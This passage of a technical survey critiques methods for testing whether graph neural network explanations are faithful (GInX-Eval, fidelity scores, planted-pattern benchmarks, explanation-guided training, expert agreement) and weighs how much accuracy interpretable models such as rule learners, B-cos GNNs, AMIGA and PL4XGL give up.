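| MUTAG | GIN | -1.00 | -1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

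The sampled scores are almost perfect in seven of the eight settings, while the original ones are often close to useless. But each correlation compares explanations with the same share of wrong links added, so the table shows that the sampled scores detect missing links, but not whether they detect superfluous ones. According to the paper, neither the sampled nor the original scores penalise large explanations.

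Small removals can also miss links that can substitute for each other. In the example with five links, the prediction changes if a1 and c1 are both removed, but not if only one of them is. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, both are removed in 1% of samples, so 50 samples have only about a 40% chance of including at least one where both are gone. The probability version still changes when only one of them is removed, but by much less.

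### Retraining on the altered graphs

Amara and colleagues instead make the model familiar with the altered graphs. GInX-Eval, their procedure, has four steps:

1. Explain every training and test graph and rank its links by importance.
2. Delete the top 10% of links from every graph.
3. Continue training the model on the reduced training graphs, then measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
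4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.

The GInX score is 1 minus the accuracy. A high score means that the deleted links carried information the model could not get elsewhere.

On six datasets for graph classification, deleting random links harmed predictions more than deleting the links chosen by occlusion, PGExplainer and several gradient methods. Deleting the links chosen by GNNExplainer and GSAT did roughly as much harm as deleting random ones. But on all but one of the datasets with known explanations, deleting random links also did about as much harm as deleting the correct ones. Amara and colleagues suggest that random deletions hit a few of the correct links, and that losing even a few breaks the pattern. Because the test barely separates correct explanations from random ones on most of these datasets, doing no better than random is little reason to reject an explainer.

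Further training also produces a different model, as in the meta-path experiment that retrained on pruned graphs. If links like a1 disappear from every paper, the new model can learn to rely on citations and keywords instead, and a1 then gets a low score even if the original model depended on it.

The deletions can even reveal the class. Suppose an explainer picks citations for papers on databases and authors for all other papers. After the deletions, only the database papers lack citations, so the model can learn to recognise them that way. The model's accuracy would stay high, and the explainer would score poorly even if its explanations were accurate.

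Each round of further training took 24 to 290 seconds, depending on the dataset and network, and each explainer needs about ten rounds. Amara and colleagues recommend the procedure for checking explainers and benchmarks, not for routine use. It measures an explainer's average performance on a dataset, so an analyst cannot use it to determine whether the explanation of one flagged transaction is faithful.

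### When the planted answer is not the model's answer

Tests with planted patterns, such as those in GNNExplainer, don't require deleting parts of the graph. But they assume the model learned the planted pattern, when it may have found another way to predict the labels.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) shows that a model may not need the whole planted pattern to make a correct prediction. The most common such pattern is the house, a square with a triangle on top, which has six links. The full house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square alone and the triangle alone. An explainer that returned only the triangle could therefore be right about the model and still find just three of the six links counted as correct.

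BA-2Motifs has a related flaw. Each of its graphs contains either a house or a ring of five nodes, and a house is a ring of five nodes with one extra link. A model can therefore classify a graph as "ring" solely because that link is missing, in which case no set of existing links is the right explanation. Amara and colleagues avoided this overlap in their own dataset by pairing houses with grids.

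The reversed scores for GIN on Tree-Grid may have a similar cause. The paper on robust fidelity attributes them to GIN's limited ability to generalise on this dataset. They might also occur if GIN recognises the nodes without using the whole grid, in which case the planted grid would be the wrong standard.

One remedy, proposed in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, is to search for the smallest pattern that leads the trained model to its prediction and treat that pattern as the correct explanation. But running the model on isolated patterns again gives it inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) instead built three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation.

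Fidelity scores sometimes agree with tests against planted patterns. Tan and colleagues found on three datasets, including MUTAG, that explainers with better necessity and sufficiency scores also recovered more of the known explanation. Their comparison ranked complete methods, whereas the table above compares damaged copies of the same explanation. Fidelity may be good enough to tell a strong explainer from a weak one but not to detect that half of an explanation is missing.

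### Explanations as a guide for training

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, judge explanations by whether they help to train a better model. If an explanation identifies what really determines the label, a model that concentrates on it should do better on graphs unlike those in its training data. Their test, published in February 2026, works as follows:

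1. Divide the graphs into four groups by a property such as molecular weight, and train a GNN on one group.
2. Run the explainer, keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph, and find the connected pattern that occurs most often among them.
3. Mark every occurrence of this pattern as important.
4. Train a new GNN with a penalty on the gradients of all unmarked nodes, which discourages it from using them.
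5. Compare the accuracy of the two GNNs on the other three groups.

The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative improvement:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with guidance} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}} \times 100\%$$

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two artificial and two molecular datasets. They first used the known correct explanations as guidance. For GAT, a network with attention over neighbours, the score ranged from 0.01% to 10.58% across all 32 settings of their main table. For GIN, it was negative in two settings on one of the molecular datasets.

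These figures overstate how much guidance helps, because each is the best result from the three test groups. If guidance had no effect and each result were equally likely to go up or down, the best of three would still be positive seven times out of eight. A run of 32 positive scores would be unlikely even then, so guidance probably does help.

The eight explainers (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMask and five gradient methods) did much worse than the correct explanations. On MUTAG, most had positive scores well below those of the correct explanations, and one gradient method made the new model worse in two of the four settings. On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero, but these zeros reflect step 2 more than the explainers themselves. The most common pattern in their explanations was a plain chain of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so step 3 marked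 every node as important and the penalty had no effect.

EGS also does not measure faithfulness, because a faithful explanation can score badly. Suppose a model has learned to recognise mutagenic molecules by a feature that only happens to be common among them in the training data. A faithful explanation would include this feature, but guiding a new model towards it would probably reduce accuracy on other data. The explanation would then get a bad score even though it correctly showed the original model's flaw. Zhang and colleagues state that they aim to find the true causes of the label. That may be what a chemist wants, but someone auditing the model needs a different test.

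### Several scores at once

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, May 2026) presents a framework that replaces the single score with ten and is designed to compare models as well as explainers. Some of the scores apply only to networks that classify a graph by comparing it with learned patterns. All ten range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Score | What it measures |
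|---|---|
| A1, A2 | match with the planted answer, for single predictions (A1) and for the learned patterns (A2) |
| I1 | how often the class stays the same when the explanation stays and about half of the other nodes go |
| I2 | how often the class changes when the explanation goes, along with about half of the other nodes |
| I3, I4 | how stable the explanation is after small changes to node features (I3) or links (I4) outside it |
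| I5 | how much explanations from repeated runs overlap |
| M1, M2 | how much the explanations change after changes to the learned patterns |
| M3 | how little the learned patterns duplicate each other |

Networks with learned patterns did not generally produce better explanations than an ordinary network. On BA-2Motifs, GIN with a gradient explainer reached an A1 of 0.51, while three existing networks with learned patterns reached 0.33 to 0.49. Changing the learned patterns had little effect on the explanations, which suggests that the patterns matter less to the predictions than their designers intended. Repeated runs often gave different explanations, especially on real data.

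The framework and GInX-Eval rank gradient methods and GNNExplainer in opposite orders. For GIN on BA-2Motifs, Proszewska and Siddharth found an A1 of 0.50 for the gradient method and 0.25 for GNNExplainer. GInX-Eval ranked GNNExplainer above gradient methods on the same dataset with the same type of network. Saying that one explainer is better than another therefore means little unless the test is named.

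Proszewska and Siddharth leave out the size of the explanation because a short explanation may omit something important. But an explainer that always returned the whole graph would score perfectly on I1, I3, I4 and I5, since nothing outside the explanation would be left to change. The earlier benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) includes size for this reason.

They also choose the cut-off between important and unimportant nodes that maximises A1, or I1 plus I2 where no planted answer exists, and then report those same scores. For XGKN, their own network, raising the cut-off by 0.1 lowered A1 on BA-2Motifs from 0.50 to 0.38. They report no significant differences between cut-offs, but their averages and standard deviations over ten data splits imply that this drop is significant (t ≈ 3.2).

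*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni et al., 2026) scores links and node features separately, without planted answers. This is useful for heterogeneous graphs, where a paper node's words can be enough for a prediction, so even a perfect explanation of the links may explain very little.

### Agreement with experts

Researchers can also compare explanations with the judgment of people who know the subject. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *xFraud* for a fraud detector at eBay, which runs on a graph with the same node types as the eBay graph described earlier. Human annotators judged which parts of the graph mattered for spreading the risk of fraud, and the researchers turned these judgments into a score for each link.

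They measured agreement by the top-k hit rate, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring links that two rankings have in common. If the experts' top five and the explainer's top five share three links, the hit rate is 60%. This has to be compared with chance, because five links picked at random from 20 would reach 25% on average.

Rao and colleagues compared the annotations with GNNExplainer and with centrality measures, which score a link by its position in the network, for example by how many shortest paths run through it. The two approaches had different strengths, and each agreed only partly with the annotators, but a hybrid of the two agreed better than either alone.

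This improvement is good evidence that the hybrid is more convincing, but not that it is more faithful. Centrality depends only on the graph's structure, so it would be the same for any detector, even an untrained one. Adding it makes the explanation agree more with the experts, but may make it a less accurate account of how the detector makes its predictions.

The experts know about fraud but not what the detector has learned. Suppose the detector flags a purchase because it went to a warehouse that many honest customers also use. A faithful explanation would identify the warehouse, and an expert should reject that as a reason to suspect the buyer. If the explanation identified a stolen card instead, the expert would approve it and miss the detector's fault. The respondents in PaGE-Link's study could not have noticed such a substitution either.

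A study could separate the two properties by showing experts explanations of the real detector alongside explanations of a copy with scrambled weights. If the experts liked both equally well, their approval would depend on the graph and not on the detector.

### Checks for a reported explanation

No single test settles whether an explanation is faithful, but a few inexpensive checks can expose one that is not.

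An explanation should beat random masks of the same size. This comparison matters because GNNExplainer has done worse than random masks on meta-path models. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) included random baselines among the nine methods it tested. On a heterogeneous graph, the random mask should also contain the same number of links from each relation. Otherwise, an explanation made of payment tokens might win only because tokens matter more than addresses in general, even if it picked the wrong tokens. In the example with five links, deleting a1 lowers the probability of "databases" by 0.26, and deleting any other single link lowers it by at most 0.16, so a1 passes.

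Running the explainer several times on the same model shows how much the explanation depends on chance, and an explanation that changes from run to run is unreliable. Retraining the model may also change the explanation, but in that case both explanations may be right, because the two models may use different links. Each explanation then describes one model rather than fraud or disease in general.

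Finally, links should be deleted from the graph rather than given a weight of zero. One of the networks that Amara and colleagues tested adds the link's weight to the neighbour's vector instead of multiplying the two, so a link with zero weight still lets the vector through. In their experiments, setting weights to zero lowered accuracy by around 0.01, while deleting the links lowered it by around 0.1. For a graph built from a database, the strictest version is to delete the rows or foreign-key entries and rebuild the graph, which also removes any links derived from them.

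## What interpretability costs in accuracy

A model that people can read directly needs fewer of these tests, because its explanation is part of its calculation. The usual objection is that such models predict less accurately. This trade-off between readability and accuracy concerns the choice of model. It is easy to confuse with the trade-off in explaining a single model, where a shorter explanation leaves out more of what the model used.

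The length of an explanation matters even when the model is a simple sum that anyone can read. In the example with five links, author a1 alone gives "databases" a probability of 0.574. Adding citation c1 raises it to 0.750, and all five links give 0.786. A reader who wants to account for the full 0.786 has to look at every link.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, published by Cynthia Rudin in 2019, makes the best-known case for building interpretable models instead of black-box ones. Following this advice would sacrifice a lot of accuracy unless interpretable models are usually as accurate as black-box models.

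Researchers disagree about whether making models easier to explain reduces their accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes both views. Some researchers expect this trade-off and therefore prefer black boxes where accuracy matters, while others consider it uncommon in practice. Garouani and colleagues add that popular post-hoc methods only approximate a black box near one input, so its extra accuracy may come with a wrong explanation.

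Requiring a model to be interpretable may lower its accuracy because it limits the functions the model can learn. The restricted model can never fit the training data better than the best unrestricted one. But it may predict better on new data if the restriction keeps it from learning coincidences. Which effect is larger depends on the data, so it has to be tested by experiment.

### Rule learners, embeddings and path-based networks

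*Oracle, will I ever learn?* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, September 2026) is the broadest recent comparison for knowledge graphs. It covers 12 models, trained 20 times each on three graphs. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of nine of the models. CoDEx-S is a small graph of 2,034 entities taken from Wikidata. RESCAL is an embedding that gives each relation a full matrix instead of DistMult's diagonal one.

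| Model | What it predicts from | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | CoDEx-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | rules | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| AnyBURL | rules | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| NeuralLP | rules learned by a neural network | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| MINERVA | single paths | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| TransE | vectors | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| RotatE | vectors | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| ComplEx | vectors | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
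| RESCAL | vectors | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| NBFNet | all paths, through a GNN | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

AnyBURL is 0.11 behind the best embeddings on FB15k-237 and 0.03 behind on WN18RR. However, the embeddings used settings that earlier researchers had tuned for these two graphs, while AnyBURL and AMIE used the defaults. Eiter and colleagues let AnyBURL learn for an hour and got 0.33 on FB15k-237 and 0.50 on WN18RR, which would almost close the gap. The correct answer was in the top ten (Hits@10) for 51% of queries on FB15k-237 and 57% on WN18RR.

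The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, partly because they treat ties differently. Ties are common when one rule predicts many candidates. If ten candidates share the highest score, Méroué and colleagues give the correct one rank 10, for a reciprocal rank of 0.1. The formula of Eiter and colleagues counts only candidates with a strictly higher score, so the correct one gets rank 1. This favours AnyBURL in the one-hour results.

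The test sets also differ, which works against AnyBURL. Méroué and colleagues left out test triples with entities that never occur in the training data, which removed 210 of the 3,134 on WN18RR, while Eiter and colleagues list all 3,134. If AnyBURL scored nothing on those 210, leaving them out would raise its score from 0.50 to 0.53, above every embedding in the table. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes, so the accuracy lost by using rules instead of embeddings could be anywhere from nothing to 0.11.

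NBFNet's accuracy may also depend heavily on its settings. It is clearly the most accurate model on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, where it ran with its developers' settings. On CoDEx-S, it ran with the settings for FB15k-237 and was less accurate than most of the embedding models.

More opaque models aren't always more accurate. TransE is as opaque as any embedding and comes last on WN18RR. NBFNet is partly readable because it computes along paths, and it beats all the embeddings on the two graphs it was tuned for. So restricting a model to paths need not reduce its accuracy. Accuracy drops when each path must also be an instance of a rule that a person can read. AnyBURL, which requires this, scores 0.08 to 0.16 lower than NBFNet on FB15k-237 and 0.09 to 0.11 lower on WN18RR, depending on which of its two results is compared.

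### Which predictions each kind of model gets right

An average can hide that two models succeed on different queries, so Méroué and colleagues checked which queries each model solved. They counted a query as solved if any of the model's 20 runs ranked the correct answer first. On FB15k-237, 10% of the queries were solved by all 12 models, 38% by none, and 7% only by NBFNet. That 7% is the clearest sign of what the more readable models miss.

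Models that work in similar ways tended to succeed on the same queries. On FB15k-237, the embedding models formed one group. AnyBURL and AMIE formed another, with NeuralLP and MINERVA close by, and NBFNet was separate from all of them. But two runs of NBFNet could differ as much as two different embedding models did.

Readable rules lose little accuracy on WN18RR because so much of the task follows a single regularity. For 36% of all test queries, the relation nearly always holds in both directions and the training data contain the reverse triple, so a one-line rule can answer them. These queries make up 98% of those that every run got right (after Méroué and colleagues excluded the weakest models) and none of those that every run got wrong.

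On FB15k-237, the median answer to an easy query had appeared 966 times in the training data as an answer for the same relation, compared with 5 times for a hard query. Hard queries had more correct answers in the training data, with a median of 27 compared with 1 for easy queries.

Méroué and colleagues then asked how well an ideal combination of models could do. Their "oracle" takes the best rank that any run gave the correct answer. With 20 runs of ComplEx, the mean reciprocal rank on FB15k-237 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. With 20 runs of NBFNet, it rises from 0.41 to 0.58, and with all 240 runs of the 12 models, it reaches 0.69. They conclude that the models capture complementary knowledge.

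That conclusion is too strong, because the oracle uses the correct answer to choose the run. If a model picks at random between the correct answer and a wrong one, at least one of 20 runs will almost certainly be right, even though each run has only a 50% chance. Existing ways of combining models improve accuracy much less than the oracle does, so it is unclear how much accuracy a rule learner could gain by passing its difficult queries to an opaque model.

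### How many rules does a readable model need?

AnyBURL may produce millions of rules, too many for anyone to review, so Eiter and colleagues tested in October 2026 how much accuracy it loses without most of them. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, calculated from the top 100 candidates.

| Rules kept after one hour of learning | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.332 | 0.496 | 0.566 |
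| 10% with the highest support | 0.324 | 0.491 | 0.527 |
| 1% with the highest support | 0.295 | 0.483 | 0.500 |
| 1%, with a quota for each relation | 0.304 | 0.480 | 0.503 |
| 1% with the highest confidence | 0.106 | 0.356 | 0.457 |

Discarding 99% of the rules lowers accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.07 if the remaining rules are those with the most support (the ones that correctly predict the most training triples). The quotas in the fourth row are based on how often each relation occurs in the validation set. They ensure that rare relations keep some rules, since a rule that predicts birthplaces can't answer a query about employers.

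Choosing rules by confidence works badly because many high-confidence rules apply to only a few cases. Eiter and colleagues found that on FB15k-237, the top 1% of rules by AMIE's version of confidence produced the correct answer, at any rank, for only 15% of queries, compared with 89% for the top 1% by support. When the high-confidence rules did produce the correct answer, they ranked it much higher, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.61 against 0.33. A person choosing rules to read faces the same problem, since the most reliable rules may explain little of what the model usually does.

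A simpler way to get fewer rules is to stop AnyBURL sooner. At the same number of rules, this usually gave worse results than pruning:

| Graph | Number of rules | Stopped early | Pruned by support |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 64 | 0.131 | 0.418 |
| CoDEx-S | 1,292 | 0.247 | 0.367 |
| YAGO3-10 | 2,742 | 0.055 | 0.461 |
| YAGO3-10 | 16,315 | 0.492 | 0.497 |
| FB15k-237 | 34,102 | 0.174 | 0.273 |

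AnyBURL often has to produce many rules before it finds the good ones, so pruning helps most when the target is small. The exception was Nations, where stopping early scored 0.84 and pruning 0.50, but this graph has only 201 test triples. Pruning still requires the full hour of learning first.

The 64 rules for WN18RR preserve 84% of the full model's score, and a person could read them all in a few minutes. No similarly short set of rules works on FB15k-237, where even 34,102 rules score 0.06 below the full model. The accuracy lost by using a model short enough to read in full therefore varies greatly between graphs.

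### Choosing rules with a probabilistic circuit

Patil, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets*, also try to replace a large set of rules with a small one. They look for rules that work together instead of scoring each rule separately:

1. Give every rule a switch that can be on or off.
2. For each training triple, record the rules that predict it as "on". Treat the other switches as unknown.
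3. Learn a joint probability distribution over all the switches.
4. Rank the rules by the probability that their switch is on, and keep those at the top.

The distribution is a probabilistic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications. Its structure allows the probability of any switch to be calculated exactly, in time proportional to the circuit's size. The circuit can also represent dependencies, such as the one between two rules that usually predict the same triples.

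On CoDEx-S, 1,000 rules chosen this way put the correct answer in the top ten for 42.6% of queries, the same as AnyBURL's 20,000 most confident rules. Of the larger set, 7,782 rules were never used. The average number of rules per query fell from 15.9 to 1.7, which also shortened individual explanations. On FB15k-237, the method kept 87% of the best Hits@10 with 85% fewer rules. Patil and colleagues report that the smaller sets kept an average of 91% of peak performance across eight graphs.

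That peak is lower than what AnyBURL can achieve, because Patil and colleagues let it learn for only ten seconds. On WN18RR, their best Hits@10 for AnyBURL was 50.0%, whereas Eiter and colleagues got 57.2% after an hour of learning. The reported 31-fold improvement over the same number of confident rules comes largely from one small biomedical graph, UMLS, where Hits@10 improved 214-fold. On the other graphs for which Patil and colleagues give a ratio, it improved 1.4-fold to 17-fold.

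The more serious problem is that the comparison uses only confidence, which Eiter and colleagues found to be a poor way of choosing rules. The circuit's ranking may in fact be close to a ranking by support. The training data record only switches that are on, so a distribution in which every switch is always on would fit them perfectly. Training moves towards this solution and stops after 10 to 100 rounds. If the switches were independent, each round would change a rule's probability $p$ to

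$$p_{new} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{n}{N}\Big)(1 - p)$$

where $n$ is the rule's support and $N$ is the number of all training triples. Rules with more support approach 1 faster. If all the rules started from the same probability, their order when training stopped would be exactly the order of their support. The actual circuit also takes dependencies into account, but only a comparison with the simple ranking by support would show whether they help.

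### Networks whose output splits into exact contributions

For GNNs, some recent designs keep a neural network but build it so that its output is a sum of contributions from individual nodes. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, do this by replacing the usual layers with the B-cos transform. For an input vector $x$ and a weight vector $w$ of length 1, its output is

$$f(x) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} \; (w \cdot x)$$

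where $\cos(x, w)$ is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With $B = 1$, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With a larger $B$, the output shrinks unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. Take $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $B = 2$. The input (3, 4) points in exactly the same direction and gives 5, while the equally long input (5, 0) gives only 1.8 instead of 3.

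For a given input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries. For (3, 4), the two entries contribute 1.8 and 3.2. A GNN that sums the vectors of each node's neighbours preserves this property from layer to layer. Multiplying the weights together gives the exact contribution of every feature of every node to the final score. This takes about 1 millisecond per graph, compared with about 300 milliseconds for GNNExplainer.

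"Exact" has a limited meaning here, because the weights depend on the whole input. Deleting the second entry of (3, 4) lowers the output from 5 to 1.08, a drop of 3.92, although the entry's contribution was 3.2. The contributions account for the output on this input, but to find out what would happen without a given node, one still has to delete it and run the model again.

Groß and colleagues compared their network, published in May 2026, with an ordinary GIN and with GSAT. The table gives F1 scores, with $B = 2$.

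| Dataset | Ordinary GIN | B-cos | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs (planted patterns) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene (molecules built for the test) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MNIST-75sp (digits) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PATTERN (artificial, node classes) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MolHIV (molecules) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The B-cos network loses 6 to 8 points on the two standard molecular datasets and nothing on the artificial tasks. Its gain on digits is uncertain, because a second table in the same paper lists the ordinary GIN at about 0.90 instead of 0.86. GSAT's scores may also be too low, since Groß and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance.

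The analyst can trade accuracy for interpretability, within a narrow range, by changing $B$. On NCI1, the F1 score rose from 0.58 at $B = 1$ to 0.70 at $B = 2$ and then declined slightly. On the datasets with known explanations, agreement with those explanations kept improving up to $B = 3$.

### Adding up features, shapes and their interactions

Graph additive models are stricter because they build the prediction from functions that each take a single number as input and can be drawn as a curve. GNAN, the first such model for graphs, has one function for each feature and another for the distance between nodes, and it multiplies each feature function by the distance function. Doubling the distance function and halving all the feature functions leaves every prediction unchanged, so the size of the curves means little by itself.

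AMIGA, from Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, avoids this by separating the effects. It first finds motifs, small shapes such as triangles that occur more often in the training graphs than in randomly rewired copies. Its score for a graph is

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_v \Big[ F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)\,B(c_v) \Big]$$

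where $x_v$ contains the features of node $v$, and $c_v$ measures how many motifs of each kind the node belongs to. $F$ is the effect of the features, $S$ that of the motifs, and the product $A \cdot B$ that of particular features in particular motifs. Each of the four functions is a sum of curves. AMIGA shifts them so that they average zero over the training graphs, which leaves only one way to divide the score between features, motifs and interactions.

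For one molecule in a mutagenicity test, the features contributed -0.70 to the score, the motifs 0.12 and the interactions -2.25. Adding the constant $\beta_0$ of 0.67 gave a score of -2.16, or a probability of about 10% for the class coded as positive. Three bromine atoms in one kind of motif contributed -0.64 each, which made up most of the interaction total. Other atoms in the same motif could raise the score, so a list of important motifs would not have explained this prediction.

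In October 2026, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues compared AMIGA with three ordinary GNNs. AMIGA was far more accurate than all three on two artificial tasks with known patterns. On one of these, its average error was 4.2, compared with 108.4 for the best ordinary GNN. On real data, at least one ordinary GNN was always better than AMIGA. AMIGA's AUC was 0.02 to 0.10 below that of the best GNN on four classification datasets, and its error was 1.6 to 7.6 times that of the best GNN on four tasks that predict properties of molecules. GNAN beat all three ordinary GNNs on one protein dataset, but only by 0.82 to 0.81.

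### One readable pattern or a network that combines many

Comparing two related models shows more directly how accuracy gains can affect an explanation. One of them, PL4XGL, describes graphs with short programs in a language called GDL. For example, a program might match any graph in which a node with a value between 3 and 4 is joined to a node with a value of 2. PL4XGL classifies a graph by the highest-scoring program that matches it and returns that program as the explanation. The program alone determines the class, so the explanation is sufficient by design.

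*GDLNN* (Jeon and Park, 2025) uses the same kind of programs but checks many at once. Each program gives a 1 if it matches the graph and a 0 if it doesn't, and a standard neural network predicts the class from these values. The table shows GDLNN's percent accuracy on nine datasets.

| Dataset | Number of graphs | Ordinary GIN | PL4XGL | GDLNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 94.0 | 100 | 100 |
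| PTC | 344 | 61.2 | 67.6 | 68.8 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 71.3 | 62.1 | 68.1 |
| BACE | 1,513 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| BBBP | 2,039 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 81.3 | 72.7 | 83.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 81.0 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

GDLNN is more accurate than PL4XGL on seven datasets, and both reach 100% on the other two. The median gain is 1.9 points, but the gain on ENZYMES, which has six classes instead of two, is 18.3 points.

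In return, GDLNN again needs a post-hoc explainer, because the network that combines its readable programs is not itself readable. Jeon and Park use LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input to estimate which programs mattered. The resulting explanation is only an approximation, and it was less faithful than PL4XGL's on both datasets for which they plot results. LIME selected between 5 and 1,000 programs, so the user has to choose between a short explanation and a more complete one. GDLNN still gave a better balance of brevity and faithfulness than a standard GNN with SubgraphX, an explainer that searches for important subgraphs.

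PL4XGL's results partly support the view that readability need not reduce accuracy. It beat the ordinary GIN on five of the nine datasets while giving a single pattern as the reason for each prediction. But some of these wins are weak evidence, because each test set held only a tenth of the data. The MUTAG result rests on about 19 molecules, so each molecule changes the accuracy by about 5 points.

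### When the cost appears

All three of these GNN studies use NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds screened for activity against lung cancer. Their designs can therefore be compared by measuring each against the ordinary GIN from its own study.

| Model | Difference from GIN, in points | Measure | What makes the final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGA | -10.0 | AUC | a sum of curves |
| PL4XGL | -8.6 | accuracy | one pattern |
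| B-cos | -8 | F1 | a sum of exact contributions |
| GSAT | -2 | F1 | a neural network, from a selected subgraph |
| GDLNN | +2.0 | accuracy | a neural network, from readable patterns |

The measures and data splits differ, so the exact order means little. But the models that explain their whole output lost 8 to 10 points, while those that leave the final step to an ordinary neural network lost 2 or gained 2. A small loss in accuracy can therefore mean that part of the model is still opaque. This matters a great deal for GSAT, because the subgraph it selects may be unrelated to how the network reached its answer.

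The loss in accuracy also depends on the task. It was close to zero where one clear pattern determines the answer, as in BA-2Motifs and for the reversed facts in WN18RR. It was larger on NCI1 and FB15k-237, where predictions probably draw on many weak pieces of evidence. A model has to leave out some of that evidence or become too long to read. AnyBURL, for example, is most accurate on FB15k-237 with millions of rules.

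These experiments give limited evidence about heterogeneous graphs. The knowledge graphs have many relations, but B-cos networks, AMIGA and GDLNN were tested mostly on molecules and artificial graphs. AMIGA's motifs contain no type information, so it would count paper–author–paper and paper–keyword–paper as the same chain of three nodes. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues mention an extension of GNAN to heterogeneous data that change over time, but do not include it in their comparison.

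B-cos networks look easier to adapt. Groß and colleagues' proof allows each neighbour's vector to have a fixed weight, so an R-GCN could keep one transform per relation and still split its output exactly. This should let us calculate how much of a paper's score came through the "written by" relation. Groß and colleagues tested only networks that sum neighbours' vectors, and their contributions apply to nodes and features, so the accuracy of a B-cos R-GCN is unknown.

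All these comparisons also measure models without human review. A fraud analyst who can see that a flag is based on a shared warehouse address can overrule it, and such corrections may outweigh the few points of accuracy lost by using a readable model. Testing this would require giving analysts the same cases with each kind of model and counting their final errors, including correct flags they overruled.
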